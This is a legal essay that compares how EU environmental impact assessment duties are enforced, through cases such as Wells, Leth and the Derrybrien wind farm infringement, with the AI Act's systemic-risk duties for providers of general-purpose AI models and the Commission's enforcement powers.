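# Enforcing environmental impact assessment duties and the EU's systemic-risk duties for AI models

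## The two sets of duties and the ways to enforce them

European Union law requires an environmental impact assessment (EIA) before authorities allow certain large projects, such as motorways, airports and power stations. The duty dates from 1985. Since 2 August 2025, a comparable duty has required companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks of those models.

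The two sets of duties differ in who can enforce them. Neighbours and environmental groups can go to court over a missing or defective EIA. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI duties through a department called the AI Office.

The EIA rules also differ in legal form: they are a directive, which binds member states and requires them to write it into their own law, while the AI Act of 2024 is a regulation, which binds companies directly. So when an authority approves a motorway without an assessment, the state has breached EU law, even if a private company will build it, whereas the company itself is in breach when nobody has properly assessed its AI model.

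### How an environmental impact assessment works

Article 2(1) of the European Union's current EIA Directive, *Directive 2011/92/EU* as amended in 2014, sets out the core obligation. Member states must ensure that projects likely to have significant effects on the environment, because of factors such as their nature, size or location, require both development consent and an assessment of those effects before they go ahead. Development consent is the authority's decision that entitles the developer to proceed. Because consent is required, a state cannot let motorways be built without a licence and then argue that no assessment was due because there was no consent decision.

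The duty to carry out an assessment covers only the kinds of project listed in the directive's two annexes, according to *Environmental Impact Assessment* (2024), a fact sheet by the Court of Justice of the European Union on its case law. Annex I projects always need an assessment. They include nuclear power stations, other thermal power stations with a heat output of 300 megawatts or more, and airports with a basic runway of at least 2,100 metres. Annex II is longer and more varied, and includes wind farms, shopping centres, intensive fish farms and theme parks.

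For Annex II projects, the member state decides whether an assessment is necessary, either case by case or through thresholds. Practitioners call this step screening. When the authority examines a project individually, the developer supplies information about the project and its likely effects. The authority then has 90 days to decide, with an extension in exceptional cases. It must publish its main reasons even when it decides that no assessment is necessary.

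The Court has interpreted the lists broadly. In *Kraaijeveld* (1996), Dutch authorities had approved a zoning plan for reinforcing dykes along the Merwede river without any assessment. Annex II listed canalisation and flood-relief works, but it was unclear whether this covered dykes, let alone changes to existing ones. The Court held that it covered both. It reasoned that otherwise works with significant effects could escape assessment merely because they modified existing structures.

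Once a project needs an assessment, the developer writes a report. Under Article 5 of the European Union's directive, the report must describe:

- the project and its site, design and size;
- its likely significant effects on the environment;
- the measures that would avoid, reduce or offset the harmful ones;
- the reasonable alternatives the developer studied, with the main reasons for its choice.

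The report must also include a non-technical summary. Developers have an interest in the outcome when they report on their own projects, and several rules are meant to limit how this affects the report. Competent experts must prepare it, and the authority must have access to enough expertise to examine it and must ask for more information where needed.

In the consultation that follows, other public bodies with environmental or local responsibilities give their opinion. The authority informs the public, makes the report available, and gives the "public concerned" (people the project affects or is likely to affect, and people with an interest in the decision) at least 30 days to comment. The consultation has to happen while all options are still open. If the project is likely to have significant effects in another member state, that state and its public can also take part.

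The authority then examines the report and the comments and reaches a reasoned conclusion on the project's significant effects. Under Article 8a, it must include that conclusion in the development consent, together with any environmental conditions and, where appropriate, monitoring measures. If it refuses consent, it must state why. The directive requires the authority to take the results duly into account when it decides, but nothing in these articles obliges it to refuse a project whose effects are bad.

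Article 10a of the EIA Directive requires member states to set "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties for breaches of their national EIA rules. It creates no EU fine for developers.

Article 11 concerns standing, the right to bring a particular legal challenge before a court. Members of the public concerned must be able to challenge the substantive or procedural legality of decisions, acts or omissions that fall under the directive's rules on public participation. To have standing, they must either have a sufficient interest or, where national law makes this a precondition, claim the impairment of a right. Member states define both terms, but their definitions must be consistent with the aim of "wide access to justice".

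Environmental organisations can bring challenges more easily. An organisation that promotes environmental protection and meets any requirements of national law automatically has both a sufficient interest and rights that a decision can impair, so it need not show that the project would affect any particular member. The review procedure must also be fair, equitable, timely and "not prohibitively expensive". The original 1985 scheme did not include these guarantees. The EU amended the directive in 2003 to bring its rules on public participation into line with the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty on participation and access to justice in environmental matters, according to the European Commission's *Environmental Impact Assessment of Projects* (2022).

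### What providers of systemic-risk models must do

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into many different systems. The AI Act places its heaviest model duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks specific to these models' high-impact capabilities. Such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on matters such as public health, safety, public security or fundamental rights. It must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on the model.

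Under Article 51, a model can fall into this class in two ways. The first is by having high-impact capabilities. A model is presumed to have these if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic computer calculations. The second is by designation. The Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. These rules are from the text of July 2026, which the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out in marked-up form.

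Like the runway length in Annex I, the compute threshold is a crude proxy for danger that a company can check in advance. It is less rigid, though, because a provider may argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The provider makes this argument when it notifies the Commission, which it must do within two weeks of meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities or learning that its model will meet it. An airport developer with a 2,100-metre runway cannot make such an argument under Annex I. If the Commission finds the provider's argument insufficient, the classification stands. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

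Classification brings four groups of duties under Article 55(1). The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model fail or misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
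- maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

On paper, the duty to mitigate systemic risks requires more than the EIA Directive does. Under the Directive, an authority that has studied a dam's effects may still approve the dam with most of those effects unmitigated, whereas an AI provider must mitigate the systemic risks of its model. Article 55 does not specify how much mitigation is enough.

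Much of the detail is therefore in the Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 code that providers can use to show that they meet their duties. According to the European Commission's Q&A page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers have signed it. Providers that have not signed have the same duties and must use other adequate means to show the Commission that they meet them.

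Signing a code of practice does not prove compliance. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and removed the Commission's power to approve such codes by a formal implementing act. According to recital 41, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, this is because codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory complies. Only European harmonised standards create that presumption, to the extent that they cover the duties. Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code, but under the recital, providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The recital cites Article 54(2) for this, which concerns providers' authorised representatives, so the drafters presumably meant Article 55(2).

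A signatory's main document for each model is the model report, in which it tells the AI Office how it assessed and reduced the model's systemic risks. This is the closest equivalent in the AI rules to the developer's EIA report, and the regulated company writes both. An EIA report goes out for public comment, subject to limits for commercial secrets, whereas the Act's confidentiality rules cover information that the AI Office obtains under Article 55. Article 56 allowed civil society organisations to support the drafting of the Code, but Article 55 gives them no right to be consulted on any particular model.

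Providers have had to comply with the duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them date from 2 August 2026. In the year between, the AI Office held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with providers, and it intends to keep using these as its first tool. Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance.

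### A consent to attack, and no consent to attack

An EIA ends with a public authority deciding whether to consent to the project. If the authority skipped the assessment or accepted a grossly inadequate report, an objector can ask a national court to annul the consent. Without consent, the developer has no right to proceed, even though it was the authority that broke the law.

A provider of a systemic-risk model notifies the Commission that the model meets the systemic-risk condition, does its own assessment, and releases the model when it chooses, without needing the Commission's approval. If the assessment was poor, there is therefore no authorisation for a court to set aside.

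Under these rules, the Commission can designate a model or reject a provider's argument against classification, and the AI Office can now demand information, impose fines or order a model off the market. These decisions burden the provider, so the provider is the natural party to contest them. Someone who fears a model will usually complain instead that the Commission has made no decision. To challenge a permit, an objector needs to show that the authority broke the rules in reaching its decision, but challenging inaction is harder because the objector must first show that the institution had a duty to act.

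### The court routes

Four procedures in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) determine who can bring such disputes before the EU courts. Article 11 of the EIA Directive also guarantees lawsuits in national courts.

An **infringement action** (Articles 258 and 260 TFEU) is a case the Commission brings against a member state before the Court of Justice for breaching EU law. The Commission must first put its complaint to the state and give it a chance to comply. If the state loses and still does not comply, the Commission can return to the Court and ask it to impose a lump sum or a recurring penalty payment.

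A **preliminary ruling** (Article 267) is the Court of Justice's answer to a question of EU law from a national court. Any national court may ask, and a court whose judgments cannot be appealed generally must. The national court then decides the case in light of the answer.

The Bolzano airport case shows how Article 11-style litigation in a national court can lead to a ruling on EU law without anyone suing an EU institution. Opponents of a plan to turn a largely military airfield in northern Italy into a commercial airport asked the local administrative court to annul the development consent, arguing that the project should have had an EIA. The court was unsure whether the directive's exception for national defence applied, so it referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to that Court's own summary of *WWF and Others* (1999), it answered that the exception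 covers only projects that mainly serve national defence, so the directive did apply to the airport.

An action for **annulment** under Article 263 of the treaty asks the EU courts to review a legally binding act of an EU institution and set it aside if it is unlawful. Annulling a development consent is a separate matter for national courts, because the consent is a national decision. A provider that wants to overturn an AI Office fine would bring an Article 263 action, normally within two months.

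In an action for **failure to act** (Article 265), the claimant asks the EU courts to declare that an institution unlawfully failed to take a decision. The claimant must first call on the institution to act, and can sue only if the institution has not defined its position within two months. Of the four routes, this one best fits a complaint that the AI Office has not acted against a dangerous model. However, private parties' standing is strictly limited, and a reasoned reply from the institution is usually enough to end the case.

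## The Wells quarry case and the duty to repair a missing assessment

The EIA Directive has no provisions on what happens to a project when an authority approves it without the required assessment. The Court of Justice has filled most of that gap through preliminary rulings. The most important is *Wells* (2004), which concerned a disused quarry in England.

### The quarry on both sides of the road

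Conygar Quarry got its permission in 1947, under an emergency scheme for supplying building materials after the Second World War. A road separates its two sections, which are slightly more than 7.5 hectares each. Delena Wells bought a house on that road in 1984, when the quarry had long been dormant. Work resumed briefly in June 1991. The site was environmentally very sensitive, and several conservation designations covered it or the land next to it.

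A British Act of 1991 set rules for old mining permissions like this one. If no substantial work had taken place in the two years up to 1 May 1991, the owner could not resume work until the authorities had registered the permission and set new conditions. An owner who did not apply for registration by 25 March 1992 lost the permission.

Conygar's owners applied in time, but in December 1994 the local mineral planning authority set stricter conditions than they wanted. They appealed to the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, who imposed 54 conditions in June 1997 and left some matters to the local authority, which approved them on 8 July 1999. Neither the minister nor the authority considered whether the quarry needed an EIA. Britain's EIA regulations covered ordinary mining permissions, but officials did not think they covered the 1991 procedure.

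On 10 June 1999 Wells wrote to ask the Secretary of State to revoke or modify the permission because of the missing assessment. He did not reply, and she went to the High Court. He then promised the court to give her a reasoned answer, and in March 2001 he gave one refusing her request.

The High Court referred five questions to the Court of Justice in February 2002. In substance, it asked whether approving the new conditions counted as development consent, whether a private person could rely on the directive when doing so would harm a company, and what the state had to do about its failure to require an assessment.

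### Why new conditions amounted to a new consent

The UK government argued that the quarry had received its consent in 1947. The directive does not apply to consents granted before 3 July 1988, the deadline for putting it into national law, or to later consents if the application procedure had already begun by that date. In the government's view, the decisions of the 1990s only regulated the details of an activity that Britain had already approved.

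The Commission, by contrast, argued that national law determined when an authority had granted consent, so the Court should not answer the question. The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that "development consent" is a term of EU law and must have the same meaning in every member state, whatever each country calls its decisions.

The Court then reasoned that, without the new decisions, the old permission would have lapsed and nobody would have had the right to work the quarry. It concluded that the decisions had replaced "not only the terms but the very substance" of the 1947 permission and together made up a new consent. This reasoning depended heavily on the fact that the permission would otherwise have expired, so it doesn't turn every adjustment of an old permit into a new consent.

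The ruling left open whether Conygar needed a full assessment. Quarries of this kind were in Annex II, so the authorities first had to screen the project.

The Court also held that when a main decision sets the limits and a later one fills in the details, the authority must assess the effects before the main decision. It can leave an effect to the later stage only if it could not have identified that effect earlier. Without this rule, an authority could settle the important questions before studying the environmental effects.

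### Why Wells could rely on the directive against the state

People can often rely on a directive in a national court even if the state has failed to write it into its own law. Lawyers call this direct effect. But a directive cannot by itself create obligations for private persons, so one private party cannot use it to impose a duty on another.

Wells was suing the state, but the quarry owners would bear the consequences if she won. The UK government called this "inverse direct effect". It argued that using the directive to make the state deprive a private company of its rights was as objectionable as enforcing the directive against the company itself.

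The Court of Justice held that an individual cannot rely on a directive against the state if the state's obligation is directly linked to an obligation that the directive places on someone else. However, "mere adverse repercussions" on other people's rights do not prevent this, even when they are certain to occur. The state itself had a duty to make sure that the authorities assessed the quarry, and any halt to work in the meantime was the result of the state performing that duty late.

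Wells wanted the authorities to withhold permission until they had the assessment they should have had already. She was not asking the court to make the owners write a report, and the directive would have let them abandon the quarry instead. One could object that the directive also requires the developer to supply the environmental information, a point the judgment does not discuss.

Most private projects involve an objector, an authority and a developer, as this one did. If the government's argument had succeeded, neighbours could have relied directly on the directive mainly against public works, and would have needed adequate national legislation for everything else. According to a note by Landmark Chambers, whose barristers represented the UK government, the English Court of Appeal in *Huddleston* had already taken an approach to direct effect consistent with this ruling.

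The government also argued that Wells had acted too late, since she should have challenged the 1997 decision promptly. The Court rejected this because the consent procedure was still unfinished when she wrote to the Secretary of State, and final approval came four weeks after her letter. The judgment is therefore less helpful to objectors who first complain years after the last decision.

### What the authorities must undo

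The duty to repair the missing assessment comes from the principle that member states must cooperate sincerely with the EU, now in Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union. The Court of Justice had long held that this principle requires them to "nullify the unlawful consequences" of a breach of EU law. Every public body must do this within its own powers, so a minister or a local planning authority cannot wait for a court order.

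In an EIA case, the authorities must take all measures within their powers to ensure the project gets the examination it missed. The Court named revoking or suspending the consent so that an assessment can take place. The state must also make good any harm that its failure caused. As an alternative to revocation or suspension, the national court may consider whether the claimant can obtain compensation, but only "if the individual so agrees". On a natural reading, the state cannot insist on compensating a neighbour who would rather have the assessment.

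EU law leaves the detailed procedural rules for these remedies to each member state, on two conditions. The rules must be no less favourable than those for similar domestic claims (the principle of equivalence), and they must not make it impossible in practice or excessively difficult to exercise a right under EU law (the principle of effectiveness).

The High Court therefore had to decide whether English law allowed revocation or suspension. This seems to weaken the judgment, because the Court of Justice required the authorities to use every available measure but left national law to determine which measures were available. The limitation probably mattered little in Wells's own case. The Town and Country Planning Act 1990 let authorities revoke or modify a permission at any time before the authorised work was complete, and another provision let them order mining to stop.

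### Damages for a missing assessment

Compensation has been difficult to get. The claimant in the Court of Justice case *Jutta Leth v Republik Österreich, Land Niederösterreich* (2013) owned a house in the security zone of Vienna airport. After Austria joined the EU in 1995, its authorities approved and completed several airport extensions without an EIA. In 2009 Leth sued the Austrian state and the province of Lower Austria for €120,000, mainly because aircraft noise had reduced the value of her house. She also asked for a declaration that they would be liable for future damage, including harm to her health.

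The first court held that she had brought her claims too late. The appeal court allowed the claim about future damage to continue but rejected the €120,000 claim because it held that the EIA rules did not protect people against purely financial loss. The Austrian Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether that was right.

The Court of Justice accepted part of Leth's argument. It held that an EIA need not estimate a project's effect on house prices, but must cover the effect of noise on people who use the buildings. It also confirmed that the directive gives the people concerned a right to have a project's effects assessed and to be consulted. If noise makes a home less fit to live in, a fall in its price can be a direct economic consequence of an environmental effect, and the directive aims to prevent such losses. It does not aim to prevent other economic losses, such as certain competitive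 disadvantages.

But EU law entitles people to damages from the state only if the rule was intended to confer rights on individuals, the breach was sufficiently serious, and the breach directly caused the loss. Leth's problem was causation. The directive does not prohibit harmful projects or fix how much weight authorities must give their effects, so Austria could have assessed the extensions properly and still approved them, with the same noise and the same fall in house prices. The Court concluded that, in principle, a missing assessment does not by itself entitle a homeowner to compensation for such a loss.

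It left the final decision on causation to the Austrian courts and allowed national law to be more generous. The environmental barrister Stephen Tromans suggests in *Legal brief* that claimants may still be able to prove the link. A homeowner would presumably need evidence that a proper assessment would have changed the decision, for example by leading to fewer night flights or a soundproofing scheme. Such evidence is hard to find when nobody did the assessment. A claimant with a good legal case may therefore still get no compensation for the house, which makes revocation and suspension the more important remedies.

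The reasoning in *Leth* would not apply straightforwardly to the AI rules, because a claimant could point to a breach of the duty to mitigate systemic risks as well as the duty to assess them.

### When the time limit has run out

National time limits also restrict revocation. The Court of Justice's *Stadt Wiener Neustadt* (2016) concerned an Austrian plant that shreds plastic waste into fuel. In December 2002 the provincial governor approved an increase in its capacity from 9,990 to 34,000 tonnes a year without an EIA. Austrian law gave the authorities three years to annul a consent granted in breach of the EIA rules, but they did not annul this one in that time.

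In 2009 the Austrian parliament went further and passed a law under which projects whose consents were by then too old to annul would count as approved under the EIA legislation. In 2014 the province's environmental ombudsman asked whether the plant needed an assessment. The provincial government relied on this law to answer that it did not, and the city of Wiener Neustadt challenged that answer.

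The Court of Justice accepted the three-year limit in principle, because reasonable time limits protect both the authority and the individual from endless uncertainty without making it excessively difficult to enforce EU rights. But a state cannot treat the expiry of the limit as curing the breach, so a law that deems projects lawfully authorised once the limit has expired is incompatible with the directive.

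Austria also could not rely on the directive's exception for projects that a legislature adopts in detail through a specific act, because parliament had no information about the plants' environmental effects when it passed the 2009 provision approving them.

A consent that can no longer be challenged may still be unlawful. If the operator later needs another consent for physical works connected with the project, the authority must take into account that the earlier stage was never assessed and make sure that an assessment takes place. An operator that never needs another consent may be able to carry on for decades. The state must still make good any harm caused by its failure to require an assessment, although *Leth* shows how hard this duty is to enforce.

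### Assessing a plant that already exists

If a court annuls a consent after the developer has finished building, the authority can demand demolition, or it can assess the project late and perhaps approve it again, which lawyers call regularisation. In *Comune di Corridonia* (2017), the Court of Justice set out when EU law allows regularisation.

The case involved two biogas power plants in the Italian region of Marche. VBIO1, the company behind the first, asked the province in October 2011 to examine whether its plant needed an EIA. A month later, a new regional law exempted plants below a certain heat output. The province closed its examination and the region approved the plant. The second plant, in Loro Piceno, also received consent without an assessment.

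The municipalities and a group of local residents and businesses went to court. In October 2013 the regional administrative court annulled both consents. VBIO1 shut down its plant and asked for the examination again, and the province decided that both plants needed a full assessment. In July 2014 it found that the first plant met environmental standards, and in February 2015 it found that the second did too. The objectors sued again, arguing that an assessment after construction could not satisfy a directive that requires one beforehand.

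The Court of Justice held that EU law does not rule out a late assessment, but set conditions. National rules must not let developers get around the directive, and regularisation must remain an exception. States cannot routinely give retrospective permission the same effect as prior consent, as Ireland had done. The assessment must cover the plant's effects since its completion as well as its likely future effects.

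The Court left the final check to the Italian court but thought this case was probably acceptable. The companies had tried to obtain an assessment, the authorities had refused because of national rules that only later proved incompatible with EU law, and the plants had suspended operations. A developer who builds first and hopes for approval later could rely on none of these facts, except perhaps a suspension of operations.

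Seven months later, in *Comune di Castelbellino*, the Court extended this approach to screening. According to the passages in the European Commission's collection of rulings, an authority may examine whether a plant needs an EIA even after the plant has been completed. It may apply new national legislation when it does so, if that legislation complies with the directive.

The objectors in Marche had good reason to worry about late assessments. Once a plant is built, the developer has spent the money, the cheapest alternatives have gone, and an authority has to be much more certain of its findings to order demolition than to ask for a different site on a plan. The Court has repeatedly explained that assessments come first because preventing pollution at source is better than trying to counteract it later. Both Marche plants passed their late assessments. They may have deserved to pass, and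 two cases can't show that late assessments are usually a formality, but these results are hardly evidence against the objection.

The Court's conditions partly address this. An assessment that includes past effects can uncover damage that the authority must deal with, and an operator that has to stop work while it waits has a reason to follow the procedure correctly next time. VBIO1 waited nine months after the annulment for a finding that its plant complied. Italian law also allowed the authorities to order demolition and restoration of a site at the responsible party's expense, but after an annulment they could do so only after a new assessment.

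How much a late assessment can change also depends on the project. A quarry or an airport affects its neighbours for as long as it operates, so new limits on working hours, noise or the area of extraction can still help them. If a developer has already drained a wetland, a late assessment can do little more than record the loss.

The European Commission also reproduces a 2019 ruling against Ireland over a wind farm, in which the Court held that a late assessment may lead the authorities to withdraw or amend the original consents. The operator cannot insist on keeping them merely because it relied on the state's mistake. But if it followed national legislation that turned out to breach EU law, it may be able to claim compensation from the state under national rules.

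## The Derrybrien wind farm and Commission action against Ireland

The European Commission can bring an infringement action over a missing EIA even when the development consent has become final and neighbours can no longer challenge it. It did this over a wind farm at Derrybrien, in the hills of County Galway, Ireland. The dispute went through every stage of the procedure, lasted more than 20 years and cost the Irish state over €17 million.

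### How an infringement action works

An infringement action often begins with a complaint. Anyone can send one to the Commission, free of charge and without showing that the breach affects them personally. The Commission can also open a case on its own initiative.

If the Commission suspects a breach, it sends the member state a letter of formal notice describing the problem and asking for comments. If the reply doesn't satisfy the Commission, it sends a reasoned opinion, which makes the legal case more fully and sets a deadline for complying. If the state misses the deadline, the Commission may sue in the Court of Justice. The Court judges the situation as it stood when the deadline expired, so a state that complies after the deadline but before the hearing can still lose.

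The Court normally imposes no fine in its first judgment. It declares that the state has breached EU law, and the state must then comply without delay. A note in the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the Derrybrien case, *Ireland is ordered to pay pecuniary penalties* (2019), gives one exception. The Court can impose penalties in the first judgment if a state has not notified the Commission of its measures for writing a directive into national law.

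Otherwise the Commission has to give the state another chance to comment and then bring a second action, under Article 260(2) TFEU. It proposes a lump sum for the delay so far, a periodic payment for each further day, or both, but the Court sets the amounts. (The daily penalties in the Turów mine dispute came earlier in the procedure, as an interim measure.)

### The peat slide

Irish authorities approved the first two phases of the Derrybrien wind farm, with 23 turbines each, on 12 March 1998. They approved a third phase in November 2001 and a different type of turbine in July 2002. The site covered 200 hectares of bog on a mountainside, with peat up to 5.5 metres deep. The environmental statements submitted with the developer's applications did not examine whether the soil was stable.

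On 16 October 2003, the peat gave way during excavation. The work disturbed 450,000 tonnes of peat over 25 hectares, and 250,000 tonnes of material moved downhill, according to *ESB lodges planning application to decommission and remove 70-turbine Derrybrien wind farm*, a report by Ireland's public broadcaster, RTÉ. The slide polluted a river and killed around 50,000 fish along an 18-kilometre stretch. Construction resumed in 2004 without a new assessment.

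The Commission was already in dispute with Ireland over EIA. It had sent a letter of formal notice in April 2001 and a reasoned opinion that December. In 2004, according to the law firm Fieldfisher's *State fined €5m*, the local community gave the Commission a report on the landslide. The Commission sent Ireland an additional letter of formal notice that July and an additional reasoned opinion in January 2005. Ireland replied three times in 2005, but the Commission found the replies unsatisfactory and sued on 11 May 2006.

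### The first judgment

In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (2008), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on two complaints, one about Irish planning law in general and the other about the Derrybrien wind farm.

Irish law required developers to obtain permission, and an EIA where necessary, before starting work, and it was an offence to start without permission. But a developer who had already built could apply for "retention permission", which had the same legal effect as permission obtained in advance. Ireland defended this as a fallback for exceptional circumstances. It argued that the directive did not expressly rule out late assessments, and that demolishing a structure might not be the best way to protect the environment.

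The Court was not persuaded, partly because Ireland itself acknowledged that retention permission was common even without exceptional circumstances. The directive requires developers to obtain development consent before starting work. The Court also thought that the Irish system gave developers a reason not to check whether they needed an assessment, since they could seek permission later.

Retention permission also weakened enforcement. A developer who applied before the authorities began enforcement proceedings could leave the project in place, and the authorities might then take no action. Ireland cited *Wells* to argue that EU law accepts remedial assessments. The Court replied that the duty to remedy a missing assessment does not make a late assessment equivalent to one carried out on time.

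This part of the case shows an advantage of infringement actions over lawsuits by neighbours. The Commission could challenge a rule that affected every project in Ireland that needed an EIA, while Delena Wells could ask an English court to deal with one quarry. The Commission also did not have to prove that particular councils had enforced the law badly. It had offered examples, but the Court found it unnecessary to examine them because the legislation itself was defective.

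Ireland had a more respectable argument on Derrybrien, which was that the first two phases had not required an EIA. The 1985 directive did not list wind farms in either annex. The EU later amended Annex II to include them, but the amendment applied only to consent applications made from 14 March 1999, and the developer had applied for both phases before then.

Building the wind farm required peat extraction, mineral extraction and road construction, all of which Annex II already covered. Ireland called these minor parts of a wind farm project, but the Court held that the turbines could not be built without them, and that the scale of the works, the deep peat and the nearby river made significant environmental effects likely. The authorities should therefore have required a proper assessment. The amended directive, which listed wind farms, covered the third phase and the change of turbine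 type, so Ireland's main argument did not apply to either.

Ireland also argued that construction methods had caused the landslide, and that even a proper EIA could not have predicted it. The Court ruled against Ireland without deciding whether either claim was true. Unlike a homeowner claiming damages, the Commission only had to prove that the required assessment had not been done.

### Back to court after ten years

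After the 2008 judgment, Ireland created a procedure called substitute consent to regularise projects that had not undergone the required EIA. The procedure provided for future cases, but Derrybrien was not regularised because its operator did not use the procedure and the authorities did not start it themselves.

The Commission brought its second action on 13 April 2018, this time only about the wind farm. Ireland argued that its own legislation limited how the procedure could begin. The Court's Grand Chamber, which hears especially important cases, rejected this argument in November 2019 because a state cannot use its own rules to excuse its failure to carry out a judgment.

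The wind farm's operator was a subsidiary of ESB, the national electricity company, and Ireland controlled it. This also counted against Ireland, because the Court held that the directive's obligations therefore applied to the operator as well as to the state. Ireland could not rely on the fact that the consents had become final. *Court of Justice comes down hard on persistent failures*, a commentary by the environmental law organisation ClientEarth, found little new in the judgment.

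The opening paragraphs of the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Commission v Ireland* (2019) record that the Commission asked for a lump sum of €1,343.20 for each day since the 2008 judgment, or about €5.6 million over 4,149 days. It also asked for €12,264 for each further day. The Court set the lump sum a little lower, at €5 million, and the daily penalty higher, at €15,000. It cited the seriousness of the breach, the 11 years since the first judgment, and Ireland's ability to pay.

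Ireland had been fined under the EIA Directive before. According to an answer published by the Oireachtas (2020), the Irish parliament, Ireland paid a €1.5 million lump sum in March 2013 over how it had written the directive into national law.

### The late assessment and the refusal

ESB's subsidiary applied for substitute consent in August 2020, nine months after the second judgment. An Bord Pleanála, the national planning board, refused the application on 4 February 2022.

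The board refused consent even though its own inspector had recommended granting it and Galway County Council had no objection, according to The Irish Times' *ESB to decommission Derrybrien wind farm’s 70 turbines*. Galway Daily's *EU Commission confirms daily fines for Derrybrien wind farm ending* quotes the board as "not satisfied that exceptional circumstances exist" that would justify consent. The board also found that remedial works could not mitigate an environmental impact it called "clear, profound and unacceptable", as Agriland's *ESB to decommission 70-turbine Derrybrien wind farm* reports.

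Both biogas plants in Marche passed their late assessments, but Derrybrien shows that such assessments are not always a formality. It is an unusual case, though, because the project had already caused a landslide before an authority assessed it.

ESB stopped the turbines after the refusal. On 16 March 2022 it announced that it would decommission the wind farm.

The fines, however, depended only on whether Ireland had carried out the assessment. Ireland argued that it had complied with the judgment on 4 February 2022, when the board finished the late EIA process and gave its decision. What happened to the turbines afterwards was a matter for Irish planning enforcement. The Commission accepted this in a letter Ireland received on 1 February 2023, according to the Department of Housing, Local Government and Heritage's *European Commission confirms closing of Derrybrien infringement case*.

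As a result, the state had complied while 70 unauthorised turbines still stood on the mountain. Galway County Council served an enforcement notice in August 2024. In July 2025 the operator asked the planning board, by then renamed An Coimisiún Pleanála, for permission to remove the turbines, work it expected to take about two years. Coimisiún Pleanála's *Case reference* (2025) describes a companion application to leave in place all the structures at and below ground level, including the concrete foundations and about 17.5 kilometres of access tracks. Both decisions were due by 28 January 2026, but the board's online files still showed neither that spring.

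Some local people would rather keep the wind farm. The operator held a public information event before applying, and 55 to 60 people attended. One complaint was that Ireland needs more renewable electricity and was about to dismantle an important source of it.

### Who paid

Ireland paid the €5 million lump sum in January 2020. By December 2022 it had also paid four instalments of the daily penalty, totalling €10.98 million, according to a ministerial answer in the Oireachtas (2022). The fifth and last instalment was €1.245 million. This brought the total to €17.225 million, made up of the lump sum and 815 days at €15,000 a day.

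All the payments reported by December 2022 came from the Irish housing department's budget and went to the Commission. None went to the people whose river the landslide had polluted, because these penalties are meant to make a state comply, not to compensate anyone.

The operator paid none of the fines. It kept generating electricity until February 2022, then lost the right to run the wind farm and had to plan its removal. ESB has declined to say what the removal will cost. The infringement action therefore affected the operator only through its development consent, as a successful lawsuit by a neighbour would have.

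This division of costs gave the operator little reason to hurry. For each day before the operator applied for substitute consent, the state paid €15,000 and the operator paid no fines. The state kept paying while the planning board considered the application, and about two-thirds of the daily penalties built up in that period.

The state controlled the company at Derrybrien and could have pressed it to apply years earlier. With a private operator, a government would pay for delays by a business it didn't own, and would need adequate powers in national law to make that business act sooner. Fines under the AI Act avoid this problem because the AI company pays them.

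### Why a complainant cannot insist

The residents who reported the landslide could not have forced the Commission to sue Ireland. The leading authority is *Star Fruit* (1989), case 247/87. Star Fruit, a Belgian banana trader, complained to the Commission that France's rules for its banana market breached EU law. The Commission did not bring proceedings against France, so the company sued the Commission for failure to act.

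The Court of Justice held the action inadmissible. The treaty gives the Commission discretion over whether to bring infringement proceedings, so individuals cannot require it to take a particular position. The action was also inadmissible because the company was asking for measures addressed to France, and the company could not have challenged such measures itself.

This rule has a reasonable justification. If every complainant could force the Commission to sue, the people who complained most would decide how it used its lawyers, and it would have more difficulty settling disputes by negotiation. Complainants can also, at least in principle, turn to national courts, which must apply EU law.

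This disadvantages people who can no longer use that other route. At Derrybrien the consents had become final, so the Commission's decision to act mattered a great deal. Such people can send the Commission evidence and comment before it closes a complaint. They can also ask the European Ombudsman to look into how the Commission handled the matter, but the Ombudsman cannot order the Commission to sue.

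### Slow and selective enforcement

The first consents at Derrybrien date from March 1998, and Ireland complied in February 2022, almost 24 years later. The infringement procedure lasted nearly 21 of those years, counting from the first letter of formal notice.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First formal notice to first action | April 2001 to May 2006 | 5 years 1 month |
| First court case | May 2006 to July 2008 | 2 years 2 months |
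| First judgment to second action | July 2008 to April 2018 | 9 years 9 months |
| Second court case | April 2018 to November 2019 | 1 year 7 months |
| Second judgment to compliance | November 2019 to February 2022 | 2 years 3 months |

Proceedings before the Court took up less than four years of this time. The longest stage by far was the gap between the first judgment and the second action. Ireland was responsible for complying during those years, but the Commission decided how long to wait before asking for penalties.

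Ireland also paid little for the delay. Spread over the 4,149 days between the two judgments, the €5 million lump sum comes to about €1,200 a day, less than a tenth of the rate that applied afterwards. The operator applied for substitute consent within nine months of the second judgment, after failing to do so for years. The timing suggests that an earlier request for penalties would have produced an earlier assessment, though one case can't prove that the daily penalty prompted the application.

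Derrybrien is an extreme example of a wider complaint that the Commission enforces EU law too slowly. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2024 that the Commission had improved its handling of infringement cases but still took too long to close them. Delay is especially harmful under the EIA Directive because a developer can finish building while the Commission and the member state are still exchanging letters.

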